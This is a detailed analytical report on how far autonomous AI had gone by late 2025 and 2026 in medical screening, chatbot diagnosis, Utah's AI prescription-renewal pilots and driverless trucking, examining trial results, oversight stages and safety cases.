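A clinic in Bangladesh let AI software decide which patients saw a specialist. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, ran the AI test on eligible patients every day but used the results only on days chosen at random. On those 51 days, 331 of the 494 patients tested got a clear result and finished their visit without seeing a specialist, and other patients took their places. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, against 1.14 on the 54 ordinary days, a rise of 40 per cent. Counting patients without diabetes as well, the rise was about 20 per cent.

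Of these trials, this one best supports the prediction about autonomy, because real patients went home on the software's decision and the specialists saw other people instead. However, it involved only three specialists, at a clinic with more people waiting than it could see. A clinic with fixed appointments would have to rearrange its bookings to benefit. The researchers, some of whom worked for the software's maker, didn't follow the 331 to see whether any later lost their sight.

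### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

The work of reading X-rays could be divided in a similar way, with software signing off the images that show nothing wrong and radiologists reading the rest. The appeal is clear in Britain, where, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The studies so far have tested the software on old X-rays and have not sent patients home on the basis of its reports.

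In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial product on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Three chest radiologists determined what each X-ray showed. The software flagged 99.1 per cent of the X-rays they judged abnormal, while the hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3 per cent. For X-rays with critical findings, the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 per cent.

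The software did so well partly because it called an X-ray normal only when its confidence was very high. It correctly cleared 120 X-rays, 7.8 per cent of the total, and left more than nine in ten for a radiologist. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, about 8 per cent of the 130 it cleared. However, the definition of abnormal was broad enough to include harmless oddities, and only one of the ten was critical.

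Plesner's group addressed that problem in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). The study counted an X-ray as "unremarkable" if it was normal or showed only predefined findings of no clinical importance. Of 1,961 X-rays, 730 were unremarkable and 1,231 were not. The researchers tested the software at several levels of caution. In the table, the second column comes directly from the study, and the other two are calculated from its percentages.

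| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays correctly cleared | Other X-rays wrongly cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 179 | about 1 | 9 per cent |
| 99.0 per cent | 344 | about 12 | 18 per cent |
| 98.0 per cent | 385 | about 25 | 21 per cent |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9 to 99 per cent nearly doubles the number of X-rays that radiologists don't have to read. Lowering it further to 98 per cent removes few additional X-rays from their workload and doubles the number of misses. The reduction in reading also depends on who gets an X-ray. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites reports relevant to screening in which 1 to 20 per cent of chest X-rays showed signs of disease. That is far below the share in these hospitals, so software might clear many more X-rays in screening.

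The Danish study compared the abnormalities that the software and the radiologists missed. The researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the original reports, 87.2 per cent, so that each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. Another radiologist then judged how serious each miss was without knowing whether the software or a radiologist had made it. The software made 27 critical misses and the radiologists made 14. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists considering the patient's symptoms and history when they read an X-ray, which the software doesn't do.

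In a 67-year-old woman, for instance, a tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist's report led to a CT scan. The software classified the image as normal at the 98 per cent sensitivity setting but flagged it at 99 per cent. In a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist missed enlarged lymph nodes that the software flagged at every setting. Software that works alone therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, it had no more critical misses than the radiologists once its sensitivity reached 95.4 per cent. Plesner wants a hospital to test one of these settings on new patients before other hospitals adopt it.

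### A chatbot that interviews patients

Software that reads eye photographs or X-rays chooses between two answers. Talking to a patient is much more open-ended, because the software has to choose what to ask and the patient may not mention what matters. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies, it often matched doctors in conversations with actors playing patients.

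*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE with 100 real patients at a hospital clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, checked its summary with the patient and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript before the visit. It also drew up a treatment plan, but the researchers did not show this to the patient or the doctor.

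One of seven specially trained doctors watched each conversation live by screen sharing, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same doctor corrected any mistakes with the patient. Because each conversation needed its own doctor, this arrangement saved no doctor's time. Supervisors made three remarks, including a correction when AMIE referred to a past operation as if it were still to come, but they did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. With a sample of that size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

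Eight weeks later, three doctors used medical records to establish what had been wrong with each of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis, or something very close, in 90 per cent of cases, and its top choice was right in 56 per cent. Other doctors, who weren't told which plan was whose, rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinic doctors', but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value.

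Those ratings are an imperfect comparison. The clinic doctors could examine patients, which AMIE couldn't, but they could also read AMIE's suggested diagnoses beforehand. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the correct answer often depended on a doctor's judgement.

The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers also excluded patients with pregnancy or mental-health complaints from the study. Two such patients got through anyway, because the reason they gave for the appointment wasn't what they wanted to talk about. A service that acts alone therefore can't rely on a booking form to keep patients inside its operating domain.

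Google's later system works by video. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), doctors equalled or beat it on every broad measure over 120 telehealth consultations set up for the study. Doctors scored 84 per cent on listing likely diagnoses, against 73 for the AI, and 90 per cent on treatment plans, against 82. The widest gaps were in empathy, checking that the patient had understood, and taking a thorough history.

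### Doctronic and the trouble with measuring agreement

Doctronic, the company behind one of the prescription-renewal pilots in Utah, compared its chatbot with human clinicians over 500 online urgent-care visits in the first week of March 2025 (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*). The chatbot interviewed each patient by text and wrote up its findings, and a clinician then saw the same patient by video. A language model from OpenAI compared the two sets of notes.

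The two main diagnoses matched in 405 visits, or 81 per cent, which some accounts give as 80 per cent. Others quote 99.2 per cent, the share of visits (496) in which the language model classified the treatment plans as compatible. Companies and critics can therefore each quote the figure that suits them without being wrong. The treatment figure is higher because several illnesses can call for the same treatment, and because "compatible" is a lenient standard.

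One case in the paper shows how generous the measure of agreement was. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, a headache and an upset stomach. The software listed a viral infection first and recommended an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had strep, saw that the woman's tonsils were red and swollen, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. The language model comparing the two plans counted them as agreeing. If the software had been acting alone, the woman would have left with a different diagnosis and no antibiotic until a test came back.

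The clinicians' opinions weren't independent either. They had the software's notes before each video call, which may have nudged them towards the same answer. In the 97 cases where the main diagnoses seemed to differ, one doctor reviewed the notes and preferred the software's in 35 and the clinician's in nine, but could easily tell which was which. Every author owns shares in the company. Hayat and colleagues write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", yet Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* announced that the software was as accurate as experienced doctors.

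The software's rate of agreement with the clinicians can differ from its accuracy. Suppose the clinicians were right in 90 per cent of the visits and each patient had one correct diagnosis. With 81 per cent agreement, the software could have been right in anywhere from 71 to 91 per cent of visits. The figure would be 71 per cent if the software had repeated all the clinicians' mistakes and been wrong whenever it disagreed with them, and 91 per cent if it had been right every time they were wrong.

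Low agreement with doctors can be just as misleading. Hayat and colleagues describe a study of 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, in which another company's AI agreed with the doctors only 56.8 per cent of the time. But expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77 per cent of visits and the doctors' in 67 per cent.

An accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee that a patient will recover, avoid a bad reaction to a drug or stay out of hospital. Doctronic's researchers didn't follow patients after the visit, so they didn't measure these outcomes. Human clinicians also provided the patients' care, so the software was an assistant by the definitions used here, despite what the paper's title suggests.

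### Trials of doctors who use AI

Supporters of medical AI cite many studies that test a doctor using it. These can show whether a hospital should buy an AI assistant, but they provide little evidence about how the AI would perform without the doctor. The doctor may have improved the results by catching the AI's mistakes, or worsened them by ignoring good advice.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews several examples. In one randomised trial, 50 clinicians made diagnoses with either GPT-4 or their usual reference sources, and GPT-4 brought no significant improvement. In another, AI advice helped 121 clinicians judge whether patients had strep throat, but the researchers had aimed to make all the advice correct, so the result can't show what happens when the advice is wrong. The review also covers 102,059 online visits in which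 clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9 per cent of the time. The clinicians could see the AI's list as they chose, a weakness shared by Doctronic's much smaller study.

AI has often done better when tested alone. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), leading language models can match or outperform doctors on some diagnostic and treatment problems. But most of these problems are written cases that, like other benchmark tasks, already contain the information needed to solve them. These results make it plausible that the software could work alone, but they don't show that it is safe for patients.

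To show that, researchers would have to let the software act for some patients, give others usual care and follow both groups. The Bangladesh trial let software act, but only on one narrow decision. In general medicine, if usual care seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 and the software harmed two, a trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AMIE's study had 100 patients, and Doctronic's had 500.

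### Surgery on organs outside the body

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal using SRT-H, a system that learned from recordings of people operating. One AI model uses the camera picture to choose the next step, which it describes in plain words, and another turns that instruction into movements of the instruments. If a movement goes wrong, the first model can issue a correction. The robot had to find the duct and the artery attached to the gallbladder, close them with clips and cut between the clips. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human help.

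The robot worked autonomously, but on organs outside the body rather than on patients. Such organs don't bleed or move with breathing, and bleeding is one of the main reasons an operation becomes an emergency. The robot also performed only one stage of the operation and didn't have to open the abdomen or take out the gallbladder. It succeeded in all eight attempts, but with so few attempts it could still have a true failure rate of about 30 per cent, which would be far too high to let it operate alone on a person.

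Work that built on SRT-H in 2026 was still largely about training. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available videos of operations, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to teach robots from less data. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) gives the robot a more limited role, following the thread as a human assistant would while the surgeon stitches. The researchers judged this feasible.

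## Autonomous AI in use with patients

At the end of 2025, most AI systems that could make decisions about patients without a doctor's approval were narrow tests that cleared healthy people and referred everyone else to a specialist. A company in Utah had started using AI to renew prescriptions a few weeks earlier, but a doctor still approved every renewal.

### How often clinics billed for the eye test

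The autonomous eye test for diabetic retinopathy had been on sale in the United States for more than seven years by then. It has its own billing code, so insurance claims give an idea of how often clinics use it. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for the eye test among about 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only one other AI procedure in the study, an analysis of the heart's arteries, had more claims.

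That is very few for a country where about 38 million people have diabetes, most of whom should have their eyes examined every year or two. The database didn't contain every American claim, but even if it held only a tenth of them, clinics would have billed for roughly 60,000 tests a year since the code took effect in 2021, or fewer than two a year for every 1,000 people with diabetes. Use has probably grown since the middle of 2023, and claims don't include any tests that clinics give free. Still, use would have had to grow enormously for the software to do a large share of the country's eye examinations by the end of 2025.

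The study also found that AI procedures were more common in richer areas and in cities with teaching hospitals. IDx built its test for ordinary clinics, but they have to buy a camera and find staff time to take the photographs, which is hard to justify if they see only a few people with diabetes each week.

### X-rays and moles in Europe, and a clinic in Saudi Arabia

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays that show nothing wrong and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it received a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. At a new hospital, Oxipit first runs the software on old X-rays, then has radiologists check the reports it drafts, and only then lets it issue reports without a doctor's signature. Hospitals that stay at the drafting stage are using it as an assistant, and the CE mark doesn't show how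 many have gone further. Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in Denmark, where it left most of the X-rays to radiologists.

In Britain, Skin Analytics' DERM software examines magnified photographs of moles and other marks on patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. If it classifies a mark as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient. At first dermatologists checked the software's all-clears, but some hospitals, including Chelsea and Westminster in London, later dropped the check. In May 2025 NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gathered more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

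A clinic in Saudi Arabia was closer to the forecasts, but its software had less authority. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Shanghai company Synyi AI had opened it with a local hospital group in the eastern region of Al-Ahsa. Patients described their symptoms to an AI "doctor" on a tablet, and human assistants took any necessary images. The software covered about 30 respiratory illnesses and proposed a treatment. A human doctor then reviewed and signed the proposal, so the software was an assistant by the definitions used here.

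### How a renewal works in Utah

Prescribing is a bigger step than clearing a healthy patient, because the software's decision results in someone getting a drug. Utah lets companies test autonomous prescribing in a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules during the test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, whose chatbot study the previous section described. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), Doctronic started renewing prescriptions in December 2025.

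A patient begins on a website by confirming that they are in Utah, naming the drug, choosing a pharmacy in the state, uploading an identity document and a selfie, and paying $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the agreement, the patient also photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name on it matches. If it can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away.

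The software then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If the records contain a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent blood tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

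Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the order came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. Fortune (2026) quotes Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, as saying that the whole process almost always takes less than half an hour.

The agreement's list has 192 drugs, from vitamin E to medicines that prevent blood clots. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. State officials say it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that is only roughly true. The list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely.

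Lisinopril and spironolactone, the two drugs in the earlier hypothetical case, are also on the list. Pharmacy records would probably show that a patient had recently collected spironolactone, which makes Doctronic's process safer than the hypothetical clinic's, but they would not show the patient's potassium level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records lack test results, blood-pressure readings and other doctors' notes. A hospital might have told a patient to stop taking a drug that still looks current in the records. The chatbot asks about such changes, but it has little to check the answer against if the patient has forgotten or misunderstood.

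Officials argued that many ordinary renewals are based on just as little information. A pharmacist in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, and online doctors often renew drugs for people whose records they can't see. The comparison is partly fair, but the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person, and that old test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service treats. The officials recommended that the company ask users to share their medical records or accept a free video consultation, but let them refuse both.

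They also proposed narrowing the operating domain. They wanted to take flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. For patients on blood thinners, they wanted the software to ask about bleeding before every refill and send the case to a doctor if there was any sign of it. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current blood tests on file. HealthDay (2026) reported that the state had dropped two drugs from the list by November.

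### When the doctors step back

Doctronic's service is supposed to become autonomous in stages. Doctors approve the first renewals before the pharmacy receives them, then review later ones after they have gone out, and finally review only a sample. Accounts differ on how many cases each stage covers. The table also includes Nolla Health, which began prescribing acne treatments in Utah in October 2026.

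| Service and source | Prior approval | Review afterwards | Later sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, signed agreement | First 250 patients | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 per cent a month |
| Doctronic, Nonalgorithmic | First 250 requests in each drug group | Next 1,000 requests | Not given |
| Doctronic, company's account to Fortune | First 250 renewals in each drug group | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
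| Nolla Health, HealthDay | First 100 patients | Every prescription for the next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10 per cent a month |

If renewals are counted by patient, Doctronic could finish the first stage after 250 people had renewed almost any drug. A rare fault with blood thinners might not have appeared by then, because few of the 250 would be taking them. Counting by drug group is safer but much slower. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine groups, such as heart drugs and eye drugs, so doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before all nine groups could leave the first stage.

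The company's executives told Fierce Healthcare that doctors would check 10 per cent of cases in the second stage (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The agreement the company signed requires doctors to review every case in that stage.

As of August 2026, the service was still in its first stage. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop" but the AI was "doing all the work". Doctors were therefore still approving every renewal on 31 December 2025, the prediction's deadline, and for at least seven months afterwards, while many headlines described the service as autonomous.

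### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent, for example when the patient needed new blood tests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9 per cent. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the escalations overcautious.

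Doctronic usually quotes 97 per cent agreement instead of 91. Both figures come from the same reviews. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and often thought the AI had been right to renew. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| The AI's decision | The doctors' view | Requests |
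|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 97 per cent figure overstates doctors' agreement with the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with it, which could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 cases where the first agreed, and queried the same share, 9 per cent, both doctors would have approved only about 83 per cent of the AI's renewals. The 91 per cent figure is better for comparing the AI with an ordinary clinic, where a single doctor decides.

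The AI was not necessarily wrong in the 9 per cent of cases where reviewers disagreed with it, since doctors often disagree among themselves about whether to ask for another blood test. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But most of the reviewers' evidence came from the AI's own interview. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor reading its notes would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

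The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic. The state later started an independent review, using ten volunteer clinicians according to Nonalgorithmic.

The table gives a rough idea of what removing prior approval would do. Doctors would no longer have to read 720 of every 1,000 requests before the patient got an answer, but the software would send out 22 renewals that neither doctor had been ready to approve. Most of those 22 patients would probably not be harmed, since the usual objection was that information was missing.

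Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. As in the Danish X-ray studies, this tuning would probably lead to more mistakes as well as less work for doctors. Utah's officials said they were in no hurry to have the AI escalate fewer cases.

### What "completed by the AI" means

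On 22 October, the public radio station KUER published more figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

Doctors were still approving everything in August, so "completed by the AI" can't mean that the software renewed all those prescriptions without a doctor. It doesn't seem to mean every renewal the AI recommended either. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72 per cent of the 2,317 requests, the total would have been nearly 1,700.

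The two sets of figures are consistent if most requests ended before the AI reached a decision, perhaps because patients gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72 per cent of the cases it decided, it made about 830 decisions to reach 600 renewals, and almost 1,500 requests ended earlier. The AI may instead have escalated far more cases after May. Either way, only about a quarter of the people who asked for a refill got one through the AI, far below 72 per cent.

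The volume is also small. The 2,317 requests average between eight and nine a day in a state of about 3.5 million people. In January, Oskowitz had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

Low volume delays autonomy too. If each drug group needs 250 completed renewals, no more than two of the nine can have reached that number by the end of September. At that pace, all nine would take nearly three years, even if patients spread their requests evenly across the groups. The agreement lasts one year and can be extended once, by up to a year. The first year ended in October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open on 19 November, so the state had presumably extended the agreement.

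### Harms that nobody followed up

Doctronic has said that its renewals caused no adverse events. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told the state of a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors had disagreed, the company rated the danger to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards protected typical users.

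An absence of reports is limited evidence of safety. The agreement obliges Doctronic to report any harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it doesn't require the company to check on patients a month later. Somebody who went to hospital with an abnormal heartbeat might never connect it with a refill, and the hospital would have no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

The state acknowledged on its page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet either, because it had left most measures of patients' health to the later stages. That order is sensible for a cautious trial, but by the time the evidence on outcomes arrives, doctors will already have stopped approving renewals in advance.

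Even if perfect follow-up of 600 patients found no serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as one in 200. And since doctors approved the renewals first, a clean record would reflect their review as well as the AI's decisions. The patients who use the service may also differ from others on the same drugs. Those comfortable with an app might be younger and healthier, or they might lack a regular doctor and be at greater risk. State officials described this self-selection as unknown.

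The 13 disputed renewals are a better guide to what the software would do alone. If they all belong to the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, doctors had safety objections to slightly more than 2 per cent. At that rate, 20,000 renewals a year would include over 400 that doctors would dispute. Doctors can stop these while they must approve each renewal first. In the final stage they would review only a tenth of renewals, so they would see about 40 of the disputable ones, and the other 360 or so patients would get their tablets without a doctor's review.

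### Acne treatment and the pilots that followed

Utah went beyond prescription renewals on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with the company's app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams, gels and other skin treatments, and prepares a prescription. According to HealthDay, the app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines cost about $50 more, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

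A first prescription is harder for the software than a renewal, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and picked the drug. But the drugs are much safer. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the software is not allowed to prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. This may be why Nolla needs only 100 patients under prior approval.

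The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that two doctors had to approve every prescription by Nolla's AI during a first stage of four weeks and at least 100 patients. Nolla therefore could not have prescribed without prior approval before the beginning of November 2026, ten months after the forecasters' deadline. Its founder, Luis Wenus, had nonetheless announced in a video at the launch that the AI could "now make that prescribing decision itself". Even in the later stages, when no clinician sees a prescription before it goes out, each one still carries a clinician's name.

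The state approved two other companies on the same day. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI as a refill service much like Doctronic's, for adults whose condition is stable, with an added check for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness uses answers to a questionnaire to assign diagnoses and draft home exercises for women with pelvic-floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. At first, doctors or physiotherapists review the AI's work in advance, and both companies need the state's written permission before they reduce that supervision. Utah had earlier made an agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI to process refills of some mental-health drugs, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

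Utah's two big hospital groups have been more cautious. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health signed agreements in October to test AI tools and share the results with the state. Jim Hotaling, the university system's chief innovation officer, was describing AI assistants when he said the tools could improve care with critical evaluation and "a human in the loop". Officials had about 40 more proposals for healthcare pilots to consider.

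States other than Utah have also created legal means for similar tests. The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman lists active sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. However, a sandbox only lets a company apply, and neither the sandboxes nor the talks show that AI has renewed prescriptions in these states.

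## Driverless trucks, delivery vehicles and warehouse robots in service

Logistics was ahead of prescribing at the end of 2025. Driverless trucks were carrying paid freight on motorways in Texas, while doctors in Utah still had to approve every prescription renewal proposed by Doctronic's software. But the leading company on the open motorway had only a few trucks, and an observer rode in them. Far more autonomous machines worked in mines, warehouses and Chinese cities, and ports had used them since the 1990s.

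### How a truck drives itself

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that develops driving systems for trucks, explains how its Level 4 system works in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The truck carries three types of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras can read traffic lights and lane markings but need a clear view. Radar gives less detail but works in rain and fog. Lidar sends out laser light and calculates distances from the reflections. Aurora's long-range lidar detects objects more than 450 metres away, which the truck covers in about 15 seconds at its cruising speed of 65 miles an hour. The lidar also measures immediately whether an object is getting closer. A loaded truck needs roughly 160 metres to stop from that speed, so detecting a hazard early helps more than reacting quickly.

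The software combines the sensor readings with a detailed map to work out where the truck is and what is around it. It then predicts what other road users will do. A car on a slip road, for instance, might speed up and merge in front of the truck or drop in behind it. The planning software chooses a path that allows for these possibilities, and the control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The software updates this plan constantly as the traffic changes.

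Aurora trains the planner on the behaviour of expert drivers but adds fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Engineers can check a fixed rule more easily than a learned behaviour, though this rule only helps if the cameras detect the light's colour correctly. The driving looks fairly ordinary. Financial Express, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes one driverless truck letting cars merge and another changing lanes to give a stopped truck more room. The trucks can't sound their horns by themselves.

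A driverless truck needs backups because nobody is in the cab to respond if the steering fails. Aurora duplicates the steering, braking, power supply, computing and communications. If each of two braking systems failed on one trip in 10,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one trip in 100 million. Independence is hard to achieve because a single software fault or flooded cable duct could disable both systems, so Aurora keeps the components separate.

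Other software monitors the truck for faults. If a tyre bursts, for example, the software checks which systems still work and pulls the truck over when it is safe. Where possible, it uses stopping places that Aurora has chosen beforehand on side roads, because a truck on the shoulder of a busy motorway is a hazard. The truck carries on if the fault clears before it gets there, but if it has already stopped, it may need clearance from a remote assistance worker.

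A safe stop works best for faults that the truck can detect, such as a dirty lens or a failed computer. If the software mistakes a person on the road for a shadow, every component may be working normally, so nothing triggers a stop. Much of the testing before a launch is meant to find mistakes like this.

### The safety case for removing the driver

Before removing the driver, a company usually completes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used safety cases. Aurora's starts with the claim that its trucks are acceptably safe on public roads and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for engineers to test. For example, showing that a truck avoids collisions might require showing that it avoids debris, and therefore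 that it can detect a strip of tyre in the lane early enough at night.

Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* describes separate safety cases for driving with and without an operator. The first relies partly on the operator's training and ability to take control, so the second needs other evidence in their place. When it launched its driverless service, Aurora (2025) announced that its software had covered three million miles and delivered over 10,000 loads in more than four years of supervised runs. Those runs helped engineers find faults, but they couldn't show directly what would have happened if the operators had not intervened.

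Aurora's engineers also try to find dangers that nobody has thought of. They know the truck can't drive safely on ice, so they keep it off icy roads. A harder problem would be a load the developers had never considered, such as a wind-turbine blade sticking out far behind another truck. Once they know about such a danger, they can teach the software to handle it or exclude it from the operating domain, but they can't prove that they have found every such danger.

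Engineers do most of the testing in simulation, where they can vary one near miss thousands of ways. They use test tracks for events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on a road, such as a pedestrian lying across the lane. Aurora reconstructed fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route. In all 29 cases where its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, the simulated truck avoided it. This is encouraging because tired or distracted drivers cause fatal crashes. But Aurora ran the simulations itself, and replaying human mistakes can't reveal new mistakes that the software might make.

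A board of Aurora's senior leaders makes the final decision. If the software fails a test, the board can have the fault fixed, reduce the risk another way, or accept the risk. A "closed" safety case therefore means the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system before the launch, according to FreightWaves. In 2026 the safety consultancy Edge Case reviewed the safety case and, according to Aurora, found it "well-structured" and "actively maintained". These outside reviews are useful because a missing test can go unnoticed in a badly organised safety case, but they don't measure how often the trucks crash.

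### Aurora between Dallas and Houston

On 27 April 2025 an Aurora truck carried pastries on the motorway between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. The company's chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the back. In *Aurora Delivers*, Urmson (2025) called the ride "pretty boring", as he thought it should be. Aurora announced the start of its commercial service four days later.

A few weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had asked for an observer in its vehicles. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports Aurora's explanation that the observer monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns but did not interact with the truck while it drove itself. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* used the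 term "safety driver", which suggests a bigger role. If Aurora's description is right, the observer did not affect the driving, but the company was still paying someone to sit in the cab.

Aurora's driverless truck service grew steadily. Truckers News' *Aurora now making driverless Houston to Dallas runs at night* (2025) and Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) reported the earlier figures below. Aurora is the original source of all the mileages.

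| Date | Total driverless miles | Trucks reported around that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | 3 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 5 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | Not given |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | Not given |
| October 2026 | More than 500,000 | 20 to 30 |

The total on 31 December 2025 was probably between 200,000 and 250,000 miles. By then Aurora was regularly hauling real freight for paying customers, and nobody approved the truck's movements in advance. The service passed the first three of the four tests even with the observer aboard.

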